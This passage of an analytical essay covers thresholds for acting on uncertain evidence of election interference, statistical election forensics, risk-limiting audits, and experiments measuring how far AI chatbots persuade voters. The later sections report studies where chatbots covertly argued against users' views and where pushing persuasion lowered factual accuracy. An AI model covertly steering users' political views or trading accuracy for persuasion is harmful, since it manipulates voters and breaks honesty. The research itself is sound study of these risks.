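Anthropic's experience shows that they also need to agree on how sure they must be that a model has crossed the line. The company built its safety policy on if-then commitments in 2023. When it revised the policy in February 2026, it reported that the levels it had fixed in advance were "far more ambiguous" than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the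 time the studies finished.

Anthropic had added the protections anyway, as it did for Claude Opus 4. But it concluded that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and sets nonbinding public goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers this better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

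A trigger such as "if the model can do this" leaves out the probability given by the error-cost formula. Kaur recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they test, and state the cost ratio and starting odds they rely on. This would settle in advance what to do with an ambiguous result.

Gomez and colleagues describe psychological harm from chatbots as a "standing condition", a continuing harm across a large population with no clear beginning or end. A trigger based on the presence of harm would always be active and soon become meaningless, so they propose that regulators define the harm consistently, monitor it continuously and intervene when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. EU rules on computer failures in finance already use fixed thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients.

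The baseline has to come from before the chatbot's launch or from similar people who do not use it. If monitoring in the invented example began after the launch, 1,100 cases would become the normal level and the regulator would never react to the 100 extra cases.

An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest proposes laws that would take effect automatically, for example if job losses mount. Such a trigger doesn't require proof that AI caused the losses. That is acceptable for retraining or income support, which workers need whatever the cause, but it would be unfair to fine a developer on that basis.

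*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments be able to revise their thresholds and the metrics those thresholds use. This is sensible for a fast-changing technology, but it also lets an official move a threshold after seeing which side of it a case falls on. Applying revisions only to later cases would remove most of the temptation to do this.

### Guesses, disagreement and abuse

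The probabilities in the formula are often guesses, including the 2% share of campaigns assumed to be manipulated. If the true share were 0.5%, a flagged campaign would have a 9% chance of being manipulated, and if it were 10%, a 68% chance. At the thresholds in the table, any probability in that range would justify an inspection but not an annulment. The guess matters most for limiting reach and for suspension, so an authority most needs better evidence for those steps.

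Adding up harms also hides who bears them. Wrongly suspending a chatbot may slightly inconvenience millions of people, while failing to suspend it may ruin the health of a few. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting such different harms on one scale involves value judgments. When they tested their scale on real incidents, psychological harm from chatbots reached the middle of five levels in several categories at once. The scale had no way to combine categories, so the harm never reached the "severe" level.

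People may also disagree about *M*. Suppose two politicians agree that there is a 50% chance that a campaign stole a presidential election. One thinks a needless rerun is nine times as bad as a stolen election, which gives a 90% threshold for ordering a rerun. The other thinks a stolen election is four times as bad as a needless rerun, which gives a 20% threshold. They will disagree about whether to order a rerun unless better evidence moves the probability above 90% or below 20%.

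This becomes dangerous shortly before an election. An official who wants to stop an opponent's campaign could do so without fabricating evidence, by making a large enough claim about *M*. If the official claims that letting the campaign continue would be 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping it, a 1% suspicion is enough. Courts can check facts more easily than they can check such a claim. Kaplow thinks a high threshold is especially valuable when a government might pursue its political opponents, but he adds that it is hard to tell in advance which cases those are, and that a high threshold also protects corrupt officials.

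Defenders of the error-cost approach can reply that fixed standards also depend on judgments about how bad each error is, but leave them implicit. Requiring 95% certainty makes sense if a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, at about 75%, makes sense if wrongly accepting a claim is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens required that a significant risk be more likely than not, which implies that an unnecessary limit is as bad as an unprotected workforce. In *Ippolito v. Power*, New York's highest court ordered a new primary although the chance of reversal under random removal was only about 5%. If the judges had relied on that figure, they would have been treating the wrong winner as 19 times as bad as a needless rerun. That ratio may be reasonable for a primary with fewer than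 3,000 voters, but it would be hard to justify for a national election.

The reply is right about the judgments, but it also matters who makes them and when. A legislature that sets the cost ratio before a campaign begins does not know which candidate the ratio will help, but an official who sets it two days before the vote does. The law should therefore fix the threshold in advance for any step that removes a candidate, restricts a campaign or annuls a result, and leave officials and judges to decide only whether the evidence meets that threshold. Officials can safely have more discretion over orders to preserve data, because a mistaken order takes nothing from voters.

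## What statistics can show about a manipulated vote count

To apply an error-cost threshold to an election, an authority has to estimate how likely it is that someone manipulated the result. Election forensics, a set of statistical methods for finding signs of manipulation in reported vote counts, can provide some of the evidence. An analyst describes what the figures from an honest election should look like, measures how far the reported figures depart from that description, and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. The calculation is usually easy, and most disputes are about the description, because an honest election will look suspicious if the description is wrong.

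### Digits

In many collections of numbers, such as company sales or city populations, low first digits are more common than high ones. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Steady growth is one cause. An investment that doubles every year takes a whole year to grow from $100 to $200, but less than two months to grow from $900 to $1,000.

First digits are of little use for detecting a manipulated count because voting districts tend to be similar in size. If two evenly matched candidates compete in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, their totals will most often start with 4, 5 or 6. The political scientist Walter Mebane therefore proposed testing the second digit, for which Benford's law predicts an average of 4.187.

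Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tried this test on simulated two-candidate elections in 1,000 districts. To simulate fraud, they moved between 0% and 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. When the districts varied in size, the test flagged 34% of the honest vote counts and 40% of the fraudulent ones. A flag was only 1.2 times as likely after fraud as without it, so it should have raised a 2% estimate of the chance of fraud to just 2.4%. When the districts were all the same size, the test flagged honest counts more often than fraudulent ones, 78% against 71%.

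In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) replied that the simulations did not resemble any real election. They used bell curves, which do not follow Benford's law, and some precincts had 20,000 voters, far more than real ones. But he agreed that an average other than 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. The averages for presidential votes in Los Angeles in 2000 and 2004 were far from that figure, and he thought no reasonable person believed that massive fraud there had gone unnoticed. In his view, tactical voting can shift the digits of an honest election, so the analyst must first work out what average to expect in that contest. This removes much of the test's appeal, which was that it needed only the vote counts.

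Testing last digits has a better rationale, which Beber and Scacco (2012) develop in *What the Numbers Say*. In large enough counts, each last digit should appear about a tenth of the time, regardless of which candidate is popular. People who invent numbers tend to avoid repeated digits such as 33, and officials in a hurry round to 0 or 5. A forger who knows about the test can easily avoid both habits.

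### Extra ballots and round percentages

Ballot stuffing is easier to detect because it raises both turnout and the favoured party's share of the vote. Suppose 400 of a polling station's 1,000 voters turn out, and 140 of them (35%) choose the ruling party. If officials add 300 ballots for that party, turnout rises to 70% and the party's share to 63%. When an analyst plots every station by turnout and share, the stuffed stations form a tail that stretches from the cloud of other stations towards 100% on both.

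Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, turned this picture into a model. They estimated the typical turnout and vote share from the peak of the real data, then simulated elections with two kinds of fraud. In the milder kind, voting units added ballots for the winner or took them from rivals. In the more extreme kind, which affected a smaller proportion of units, they reported nearly total support for the winner. The researchers looked for the proportions that best reproduced the real plot. The best fit had the milder fraud in 64% of units for Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, 39% for its 2012 presidential election and 49% for Uganda. In the other countries they examined, including Austria, France, Spain and Switzerland, the figure was zero or close to it.

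The model assumes that honest results cluster around one typical value, which is not true everywhere. Canada's plot has two clusters, because Quebec votes differently from the rest of the country. Russian officials could likewise say that turnout and loyalty are both high in some regions for social reasons.

Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, found that too many Russian polling stations reported results at or very near whole percentages, a pattern that is much harder to explain innocently. They counted the stations where turnout or the leader's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. About 19% of stations should qualify by chance, and 10,000 simulations gave the range to expect in each election. The actual number of such stations fell within that range in 2000 and 2003. In every federal election from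 2004 to 2012, it exceeded all 10,000 simulations, typically by around 1,000 stations and in 2008 by nearly 2,000. Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland showed no excess.

Russian polling stations report ballot counts, not percentages, so tired officials rounding off their counts would not produce this excess of round percentages. To reach exactly 85%, someone usually has to choose an unround number of ballots. Most of the excess came from 15 regions, and when Kobak and colleagues removed them, the tail in the turnout plot also weakened. But a thousand stations are only about 1% of the total, and some forged percentages will not be round, so the method shows that fraud happened but not how much.

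In Russia's parliamentary election of September 2026, the ruling party, United Russia, officially won 58% of the vote. According to Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026), two independent outlets put its real share at 34–35%, using the cloud-and-tail method that the physicist Sergey Shpilkin developed. One of them, Important Stories, estimated that about 18 million of the party's 30 million paper votes might be fabricated (Khairutdinov, *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, 2026). If paper voters split as the official result did, there were about 52 million paper ballots. Subtracting 18 million from both figures leaves 12 million out of 34 million, or 35%.

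Shpilkin's method estimates only ballot stuffing. If the officials in the earlier example had moved 112 votes from other parties instead of adding 300 ballots, the ruling party would still have had 63%, but turnout would have stayed at 40% and the station would not have joined the tail. The method also needs enough honest stations to show what a normal result looks like, so its estimates become less reliable as fraud becomes more common. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that this honest core was much smaller and thinner than in 2021, and that it had disappeared in the 2024 presidential election.

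### Bolivia's late votes

In October 2019 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, needed a lead of 10 percentage points over Carlos Mesa to avoid a run-off. On election night, with about 83% of voting booths counted, he led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then stopped publishing updates for nearly 24 hours, and when it resumed, he led by 10.15 points. The final margin was 10.57 points. If the booths were of similar size, the remaining 17% of booths must have favoured Morales by about 24 points.

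The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, reported a suspicious shift in the late votes, among other concerns. It later described a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5% of the count. On the day of its first report, three weeks after the vote, Morales agreed to hold new elections. Within hours the heads of the army and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico.

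Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, attributed the shift to how Bolivia counts votes. The electoral authority chooses each booth's vote counters by lot from that booth's voters. In booths where voters have less schooling, the counters do too and tend to report later, and these booths favoured Morales. In an earlier version of the analysis, Idrobo and colleagues found that a booth's region and how rural it was accounted for most of the trend. A sudden change after the overnight pause was also to be expected, because staff then checked a large backlog of tally sheets in random order. The jump at 95% came from errors in the OAS's method and code.

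Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic* defended the finding of a jump, arguing that it also appeared in separate analyses of Bolivia's departments. *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Escobari and Hoover, 2020) compared booths counted before and after the shutdown, using the 2016 referendum as a control, and concluded that there had been significant fraud. That comparison is valid only if the two groups of booths would otherwise have moved in parallel. *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024) answered that the two groups had already been converging before the shutdown.

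Idrobo and colleagues conclude only that the late shift is not evidence of fraud, and they do not claim that the election was clean. Even a small fraud could have changed the result. About 6.1 million people cast valid votes, so roughly 39,000 fabricated votes for Morales, or 17,500 switched to him from Mesa, would have been enough for him to wrongly avoid a run-off. Mebane (2019) fitted a fraud model to the booth-level count and found some fraudulent votes, but too few to be decisive.

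Morales had been out of office for months by the time outside researchers rebuilt the OAS's analysis. Other analysts could have found its errors within days with the data and code, so an authority that publishes a forensic finding during a political crisis should release both at the same time.

### The American election of 2020

After Donald Trump lost to Joe Biden, his supporters made many statistical arguments that the result was fraudulent. *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* (Eggers, Garro and Grimmer, 2021) examines the most prominent ones and checks whether each alleged fact was true and, if so, whether it would be surprising in an honest election.

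In 2020, Biden won only one of the 19 "bellwether" counties that had backed the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016. This was unsurprising, because few counties changed sides that year and many of the 19 had voted heavily for Trump in 2016. A model that used only each county's 2016 margin predicted that Biden would win one or two of them.

In the lawsuit *Texas v. Pennsylvania*, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, cited a report by Charles Cicchetti to claim that the odds of a legitimate Biden victory were one in a quadrillion. Cicchetti had tested whether Biden could expect the same number of votes in a state as Hillary Clinton in 2016. In Arizona, Biden received about 1.65 million votes and Clinton 1.07 million, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone. But nobody had suggested that chance explained it, since turnout had risen and the candidates were different.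 When Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to every state since 1960, it rejected 1,488 of 1,498 results. The US Supreme Court dismissed the lawsuit without considering the statistics, because Texas had no standing to challenge another state's election.

Other claims were false. An anonymous analysis claimed that Biden had received 5.6% more votes than he should have in counties with Dominion or Hart voting machines. After adjusting for how each county had voted in 2016, Eggers and colleagues found that Biden did less than one percentage point worse in Dominion counties. The economist John Lott compared precincts on either side of county borders and reported suspicious absentee votes in Georgia and Pennsylvania, but his conclusion reversed when Eggers and colleagues listed the counties in a different, equally reasonable order.

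Supporters of a losing candidate can search thousands of features of the results and publish only the odd ones. Even in an honest election, about five in every hundred features will be odd enough that each had less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. A court can guard against this by giving little weight to a test that the analyst chose after seeing the results.

### Close races in India

Das (2023), in *Democratic Backsliding in the World's Largest Democracy*, studied India's 2019 general election, which the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won with 303 of 543 seats. When two parties finish almost level, small accidents decide the winner, so each side should win about half the time over many such races. The BJP won a disproportionately large share of these close races.

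Das considered whether the party had manipulated the vote or had predicted the margins so well that it campaigned exactly where a little more effort would win. He judged the evidence more consistent with manipulation, in the form of discrimination against Muslims in closely fought constituencies where election observers were weak.

An article in Firstpost praised the technique but considered the conclusions likely to be "entirely wrong", partly because the sample was small. Small samples are a real problem for the method. Suppose a party wins 70% of its close races. An evenly matched party would do at least that well about one time in 17 if there were 20 races, but less than one time in 500 if there were 60. An analyst can get more races by counting wider margins as close, but that weakens the assumption that accidents decide them.

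Innocent parties sometimes win more than half of such races too. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon found in 2011 that the party already holding a seat in the US House of Representatives had won more than its share of very close races since the 1940s. Eggers and others later looked at more than 40,000 close races in various countries and found no other case like it. The Indian pattern is therefore unusual, but it does not show what caused it.

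The political scientist Yogendra Yadav thought that something had been wrong with the 2019 election but that Das's paper would not establish what, according to the headline of ThePrint's *Something was fishy about 2019 polls for sure*. ThePrint noted that Das wrote that he could not comment on the overall extent of manipulation. The BJP would have lost its majority only if at least 32 of its wins had been false.

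Das resigned from Ashoka University during the controversy that followed. He has since revised the paper and given it a milder title, *Electoral Irregularities in the World's Largest Democracy*, but still finds the evidence more consistent with manipulation than with campaigning. No court has tested his conclusion.

### What courts have done with such evidence

Courts have seldom annulled an election on statistics alone, and Kentucky's supreme court has ruled that statistics alone are not enough. In Russia, according to Meduza, courts do not accept statistical arguments and in theory rely on witnesses. Witnesses may be hard to find when officials did the forging. The analyst Ivan Shukshin found documents instead. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) describes an original tally sheet from a polling station in western Moscow that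 gave United Russia 21.5%. A member of the election commission had to fight to obtain it.

Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the presidential run-off of November 2004. Deckert and colleagues report that forensic methods other than the digit test put the number of suspect or fraudulent votes at between 1.5 and 3 million. But the evidence the court could not ignore came from Lyudmyla Hrebenyuk, an official in the president's own administration. She testified that 1.1 million votes had appeared in the election commission's totals but had never reached the president's parallel computer system. In the December rerun, Viktor Yushchenko won by 52% to 44%, and turnout fell to 70–80% in districts that had reported more than 100% turnout in the annulled vote.

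Statistics are most useful when they help investigators decide where to look. In North Carolina's Ninth District in 2018, registered Republicans cast 19% of the mail ballots in Bladen County, but the Republican candidate won 61% of them. The political scientist Michael Bitzer published these figures while the state board was investigating. The board later found the illegal ballot collection that led to a new election.

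*A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024), by the physicists Andrey Podlazov and Vadim Makarov, describes a similar combination in Vlasikha, a town near Moscow where Makarov was a member of the election commission. Officials there had stored ballots overnight in sealed bags. The transcripts of the count contained improbable sequences of identical votes, as if someone had inserted a stack of ballots, and some of the bags had duplicates with the same serial number. The two kinds of evidence agreed at eight of the nine polling stations. A court that distrusts statistical evidence could still examine the duplicate bags. Podlazov and Makarov's later paper, *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (2025), presents tests for stuffing and an attempt to reconstruct the real result.

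### The butterfly ballot

The most convincing forensic study of an election concerned an honest mistake in Palm Beach County, Florida, during the 2000 US presidential election. The county's ballot listed the candidates on two facing pages with one column of punch holes between them. Al Gore was second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a minor conservative candidate at the top of the right-hand page.

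Jonathan Wand, Mebane and four colleagues examined the Palm Beach County result in *The Butterfly Did It* (2001). Buchanan's share of the vote was far above what the county's politics would predict. The county's absentee voters had used a different ballot, and Buchanan's share among election-day voters was four times his share among absentee voters. The two shares did not differ significantly in any other Florida county. His support also came disproportionately from Democratic precincts and from people who had voted for the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The researchers concluded that more than 2,000 people had voted for Buchanan when they meant to vote for Gore. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

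This evidence would probably have satisfied even the outcome test, but it brought no remedy. The full study came out a year after the vote, although statisticians had posted similar estimates within days. Florida's supreme court held on 1 December 2000 that the ballot's design did not depart from the law far enough to void the election. Strong proof of an effect does not help a challenger if the court finds no serious breach, so the court did not need to ask how many votes were lost because of the ballot.

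### Audits that put the burden on the result

A challenger who relies on forensics has to show that a reported result is wrong. A risk-limiting audit puts the burden on officials, who must produce evidence that the result is right even if nobody has complained. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample strongly supports the reported winner. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count determines the winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

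Suppose a candidate reportedly won by 55% to 45% and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5) for each ballot drawn for the winner, and by 0.9 (0.45 divided by 0.5) for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the sample matches the reported result, 600 ballots will include 330 for the winner and 270 for the loser, and

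1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

so the audit ends after about 600 ballots. Luck may end a particular audit much sooner or keep it going past 1,000.

If the race was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to multiply the audit's score by 0.9 as by 1.1, so on average the score does not grow. The audit is then like a fair game that a gambler enters with $1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If the reported winner really lost, the chance is even smaller.

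The sample needed is roughly 6 divided by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots. Some voting systems record how the machine read each ballot, and auditors can compare the paper ballots with those records. This takes far fewer ballots, about 6.2 divided by the margin if the auditors find no discrepancies.

| Margin (percentage points) | Ballots to read, on average | Ballots to compare with machine records |
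|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 31 |
| 10 | 600 | 62 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 240,000 | 1,250 |

Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 and that 16 states already use the method. The audited races include the Senate election, which Paxton lost by 12 points. At a 5% risk limit, about 420 ballots would normally be enough to confirm a margin that wide. In Kansas that month, the secretary of state race was decided by 5,600 votes out of 1.119 million, or 0.5 points. An audit that relied only on reading ballots would have had to examine more than a fifth of them. The state's own audits of three close races changed the totals by fewer than 100 votes (Carpenter, 2026, *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after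 close-race audits tweak totals*).

American vote counts have been very accurate where officials have checked them. A study of audits from 2020 in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states found average errors of a few thousandths of a percent and no bias towards either main candidate (Dolan 2025, *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate*).

The campaign group Election Truth Alliance objects that the officials who run an election usually also certify it, whereas companies must hire independent auditors (Griffiths 2026, *Auditing the Audits*). Drawing the sample in public, as Texas does, answers part of this objection. Public sampling does not help if someone has tampered with the paper ballots, so auditors first have to establish that officials kept them secure. An audit also cannot find votes by ineligible people, so it would have confirmed the count in *Borders*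 without answering the question about the felons.

### Altered counts and altered minds

A ballot cast by someone persuaded by a false video is genuine, so it passes an audit, just as the ballots for Călin Georgescu passed Romania's recount. Forensic tests would not flag it either. Suppose an AI-written campaign persuades one voter in every hundred, spread evenly across the country, to switch from one candidate to the other. Turnout doesn't change, and the favoured candidate gains one percentage point at each polling station. Stations commonly differ by ten points or more, so the figures would not look unusual, although the switch would reverse any two-candidate race with a margin under two points.

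The Palm Beach researchers could detect votes that did not match people's intentions because they knew which voters had used the confusing ballot. Vote counts do not record who saw a campaign, so detecting persuasion in a similar way would require a survey of viewers and non-viewers, and Romania's judges did not have one.

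## How far AI persuasion moves votes, and whether anyone could prove it

Showing that a campaign changed how people voted takes a randomised experiment, because a survey could show only that people who saw the campaign voted differently from people who did not. In randomised experiments, AI chatbots change many people's minds. Studies of people going about their lives before an election find far smaller effects, often too small to distinguish from zero.

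### One conversation with a persuasive chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. After an average of nine minutes, the most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, had moved opinion by 11.8 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

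The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to offer as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common public worry, added less than half a point. Training mattered more: the researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, the same as a much larger commercial model. A regulator that supervised only the biggest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

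Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A law against false statements would probably leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

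*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effect was probably smaller because most people had already made up their minds about two familiar candidates.

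Someone can move from 20 to 30 on such a scale and still vote the same way. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives more useful figures from David Rand, a senior author of both studies. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

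Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of eight real petitions. In the first study, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause. Chatbots might therefore affect an election mainly by getting sympathisers to vote, though voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

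Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they moved opinions on immigration one and a half times as far as videos by human advocates did, though the videos lasted no more than a minute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI out-persuaded even skilled persuaders with strong incentives to win.

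### Effects in real campaigns

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied an organisation linked to the Russian government that ran accounts posing as Americans in 2016. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the organisation's posts, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the campaign's last month, the average user saw four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

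Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference in April with their vote in November. They estimated that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 points, with a 90% range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Only about one American adult in five used Twitter, so if 0.78% of them had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by about a third of a point. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election. The researchers did not control who saw the posts, so they do not treat the estimate as causal, and they could not examine other platforms or the hacking of Democrats' emails.

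Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed all political advertising from some people's feeds for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. Their best estimate was that Facebook advertising gained a party two net votes for every 100 of its own supporters who saw it, with a range from just below zero to about four. Even the most precise experiment of its kind could not rule out either no effect on votes or a gain of about four per hundred.

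*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment that paid people $150 to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks. Among 19,857 Facebook users, leaving the platform lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 points. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 1.5% of the time. But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and after they corrected for the number of tests, this result missed the threshold they had set in advance. A one-point effect across the whole electorate would decide a close state, but nearly 20,000 participants were too few to establish it.

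Research on AI content in more recent elections mostly describes what circulated. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) finds AI in every part of campaigning but mixed evidence on whether the feared harms occurred. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) adds paid livestream gifts to the tactics reported on TikTok in Romania, but does not estimate how many votes any of these tactics changed.

The best evidence on chatbots comes from an experiment that ended in October 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid registered voters in three states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 users at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject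 came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 point (range −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

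### Why the experiments and the field disagree

Survey experiments require everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot to talk to it about politics, but few people do so in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but the covert chatbot still brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. They cite Anthropic's figures for one week in late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

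Attention does not fully explain why covert persuasion had less effect than open persuasion. Even users who received a covert argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on basic income, while the open one had 212. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but even with this restrained version, users were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

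Real campaigns also mostly reach people who already agree with them. The Russian posts went mostly to strong Republicans, and most presidential advertising on Facebook in 2020 went to people who already supported the advertiser's party. Nearly half of those advertisements asked for donations. Supporters give money and can be persuaded to turn out, so campaigns have reason to target them, but a study of such advertising will not find many converts.

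The other difference is that voters in a campaign hear both sides, while experiments compare a persuasive conversation with no persuasion. If two parties reached equally many people with equally good chatbots, most of the gains would cancel. The gains would not cancel if only one side used chatbots, or if one side's argument was easier to make, as in Lin's American experiment, where the case for Harris moved opponents more than twice as far as the case for Trump.

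This doesn't make the survey results wrong, because they estimate the effect of a conversation that takes place. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already hold such conversations with voters. The American field results also may not hold elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues warn that advertising may have larger effects where the press covers an election less and opinions of the candidates are less fixed. Those conditions fit a little-known candidate such as Călin Georgescu much better than they fit Trump or Joe Biden.

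### How many people a proof would take

Suppose voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and researchers randomly choose *n* people to see a campaign and another *n* not to. Each group's vote share will vary by chance, and the gap between the two shares typically varies by √(0.5/*n*). By convention, researchers accept an effect as real only if the gap they observe is at least 1.96 times that size. To have an 80% chance of observing such a gap, they need a true effect, *d*, of 2.8 times that size:

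*d* = 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*), so *n* ≈ 3.92 / *d*²

Detecting a shift of one percentage point (*d* = 0.01) takes about 40,000 people in each group, and detecting a shift of 0.2 points takes about a million in each. The invented campaign reached 200,000 voters in a race decided by 2,000, so it had to switch just over 0.5% of them to change the result. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 157,000 people in each group, or 314,000 in total, so even an experiment on everyone the campaign reached would be too small.

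Researchers can use smaller groups if they ask people beforehand how they mean to vote. If the answers explain nine tenths of the variation in how people vote, about 4,000 people per group would be enough to detect a one-point shift. But the researchers have to ask before the campaign starts, so it is too late if a court first hears about the campaign after the election.

Selection bias is a bigger problem than chance. The people a campaign reaches may already differ from everyone else, as may chatbot users who fall ill, and the audience for the Russian posts shows how large that difference can be. A larger sample would only make a false effect look more certain.

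Effects that spread between people are even harder to measure. In 2010 Facebook randomised a message encouraging 61 million users to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message brought about 60,000 more people to the polls directly, or one per thousand recipients, and 280,000 more indirectly, as its influence spread between friends. Measuring only the recipients' turnout would have missed most of the effect.

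### How many people a campaign would have to reach

Since a campaign's reach is easier to establish than its influence, an authority can estimate how many votes the campaign could have moved by multiplying its reach by a plausible effect per person. In Romania, where about 9.4 million people voted, the unlawful campaign would have had to bring Georgescu about 350,000 voters who would otherwise have stayed at home to put him in the run-off. The table shows how many people it would have had to reach to do that.

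| Votes moved per 100 people reached | Experiment with an effect of about this size | Reach needed for 350,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot | 35 million |
| 2 | Six weeks of Facebook advertising, best estimate | 17.5 million |
| 4 | One conversation, United States, 2024 | 8.8 million |
| 10 | One conversation, Canada or Poland, 2025 | 3.5 million |
| 21 | One open conversation about basic income | 1.7 million |

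If the campaign won over only one or two of every hundred voters it reached, it could not have changed the outcome even by reaching every voter. If it won over ten, it would have had to reach more than a third of the people who voted. The share it needed to reach falls by a third if the voters it won over would otherwise have split evenly between Georgescu's two nearest rivals. That share triples if the campaign reached people a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasted.

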